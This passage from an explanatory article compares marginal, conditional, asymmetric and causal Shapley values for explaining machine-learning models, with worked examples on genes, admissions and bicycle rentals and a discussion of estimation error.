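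In the second case, a biologist is searching for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores. Conditional scores help here because they spread credit over genes that carry the same information, and the biologist doesn't care which of those genes the regression picked.

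They obtained similar results with marginal scores by changing the model to an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Tuning and fitting it took seconds on a laptop, while the calculations needed for the conditional scores took six hours. An analyst who is free to choose the model may therefore not need conditional distributions.

Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainable AI are about the model itself, and that the marginal average is the right target for those uses. They also suggest rebuilding models on independent underlying factors, for which the marginal and conditional averages are equal.

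### Scores that use causal knowledge

Neither average accounts for how the features affect each other in the real world. Two other definitions do, and each requires the analyst to supply some causal knowledge.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional average but change the weights on the orders in which features become known:

φ_j = Σ_π w(π) × (change in v when feature j becomes known in order π)

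Ordinary Shapley values give every order π the same weight w(π). Asymmetric Shapley values usually give weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a cause also gets credit for what it reveals about its effects. The scores still sum to f(x) minus the average output, but features that contribute equally to every subset can get different scores.

The analyst needs only a partial order. For the census data, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as marital status and education, and left the order within each group free. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features.

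Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. They simulated college admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department. In one version, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the other, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. About 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted in the first version, and 64% and 36% in the second. Ordinary Shapley values for gender can't distinguish the two versions, because they are nonzero in both. When department always came before gender, gender's score was zero in the first version and positive in the second. The test depends on a judgement that the choice of department is a fair way for gender to affect admission, which can't be determined from the data.

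Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but here the intervention is on the real features. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. A feature's score can then include both a direct effect, as an input to f, and an indirect effect, through other features it influences. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

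The next table gives the score of feature 1 for a model that uses only feature 2, f(x) = x_2. Both features have a mean of 0, the average of x_2 given x_1 is 0.8x_1, and the input is (1, 1). The scores of the two features add up to 1.

| Source of the dependence | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 causes x_2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| x_2 causes x_1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
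| A hidden common cause | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The marginal and conditional columns are constant because all four cases have the same data and model. Heskes and colleagues criticise the asymmetric values for crediting x_1 when a hidden cause produces the dependence, since changing x_1 would then have no effect on x_2. To avoid this, causal Shapley values require the analyst to supply a partial order and also to state, for features that the order doesn't separate, whether they depend on each other through a common cause or mutual influence.

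Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 °C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10 and 6,241 for December 3. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to season, and causal values divided the credit between the two. A reader who knows that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December may find the causal version more natural, but the paper leaves testing this to future user studies.

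Asymmetric values can also change abruptly with the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is 1. When the output is 1, each flip's ordinary score is 1/4. If the analyst assumes that the first flip precedes the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even though the first flip has no influence on the second.

Asymmetric values also don't fully solve the problem of copied features. Kumar and colleagues write that a copy known to be an effect of the original gets a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. The copy does get zero, but with equal weights on the permitted orders, feature 1 in their example still gets 0.13 instead of 0.20, because it comes first in only one of the three orders that put feature 2 before its copy. Restoring 0.20 would require giving that order a weight of 1/2.

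### Where the debate stands in 2026

Recent papers mostly treat the choice as depending on the question being asked. Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal average for debugging and for studying a model's mechanism, and the conditional average for measuring predictive importance under the observed data. Gnasso, who developed confidence intervals for conditional importance, writes that it would be wrong to present the conditional version as the only defensible one, and concludes that the two methods "answer different questions". In his example, the model is f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3, and the unused x_2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x_1. The conditional importance of x_2 is 1.28 and its marginal importance is 0, and both numbers are correct.

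Not all researchers agree. In 2024, Rozenfeld argued that analysts should not use the conditional average when features are correlated, except as part of a causal method. Researchers still have to decide which question matters in their field.

Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) made that decision in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, for a model that uses gene activity, disease stage, age, sex and tumour site to predict how long colorectal cancer patients survive without the disease progressing. Adding genes to such models often improves predictions very little, which can make genes seem irrelevant. But genes may influence disease stage, so the stage variable may already capture part of their effect. The paper therefore uses asymmetric Shapley values in which genes come before disease stage.

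They reject the marginal average for this purpose because an analyst who accounts for the direction of a dependence should also account for the dependence itself. In a linear model, for example, placing genes first would not change their marginal score.

### What the choice means for estimation

The choice of target determines which errors remain. If the target is the marginal average, dependence between features causes no error. Using a limited number of background rows and subsets still causes sampling error, but this shrinks with more data and computation. A bank can define its target as the average over a fixed list, such as last year's 1,000 applicants, and compute it exactly for a tree ensemble with interventional TreeSHAP. The scores then depend on who is on the list, so the bank has to choose a comparison group that suits its question. The average also includes the model's outputs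 for inputs that do not occur, unless the bank restricts it with a method such as ManifoldShap.

If the target is the conditional average, the estimate has both sampling error and error from the model of the conditional distributions. In the earlier example with two clusters, suppose f(x) = x_2 and only x_1 = 1 is known. An estimate of the marginal average from 1,000 background rows has a standard error of 0.10, which falls to 0.01 with 100,000 rows. But the fitted normal distribution gives a conditional average near 0.9 instead of the true value of 2.99, however many rows the analyst adds. A more flexible method would do better, but on real data the analyst can't measure how much error is left.

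Accuracy comparisons in this field also assume that the conditional average is the target. Researchers usually compute MAE against the conditional Shapley values, and MSE_v is lowest for the conditional average by construction. The marginal average therefore scores as inaccurate on both measures whenever dependence between features makes it differ from the conditional average. A team that wants marginal values has no reason to switch methods because of such a score.

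Causal and asymmetric Shapley values also need conditional distributions, so they bring back the modelling error. Heskes and colleagues assumed normally distributed features, as the simplest conditional samplers do. Assuming the wrong causal order adds another error, which more data of the same kind may never reveal, because all four cases in the table above produce identical data.
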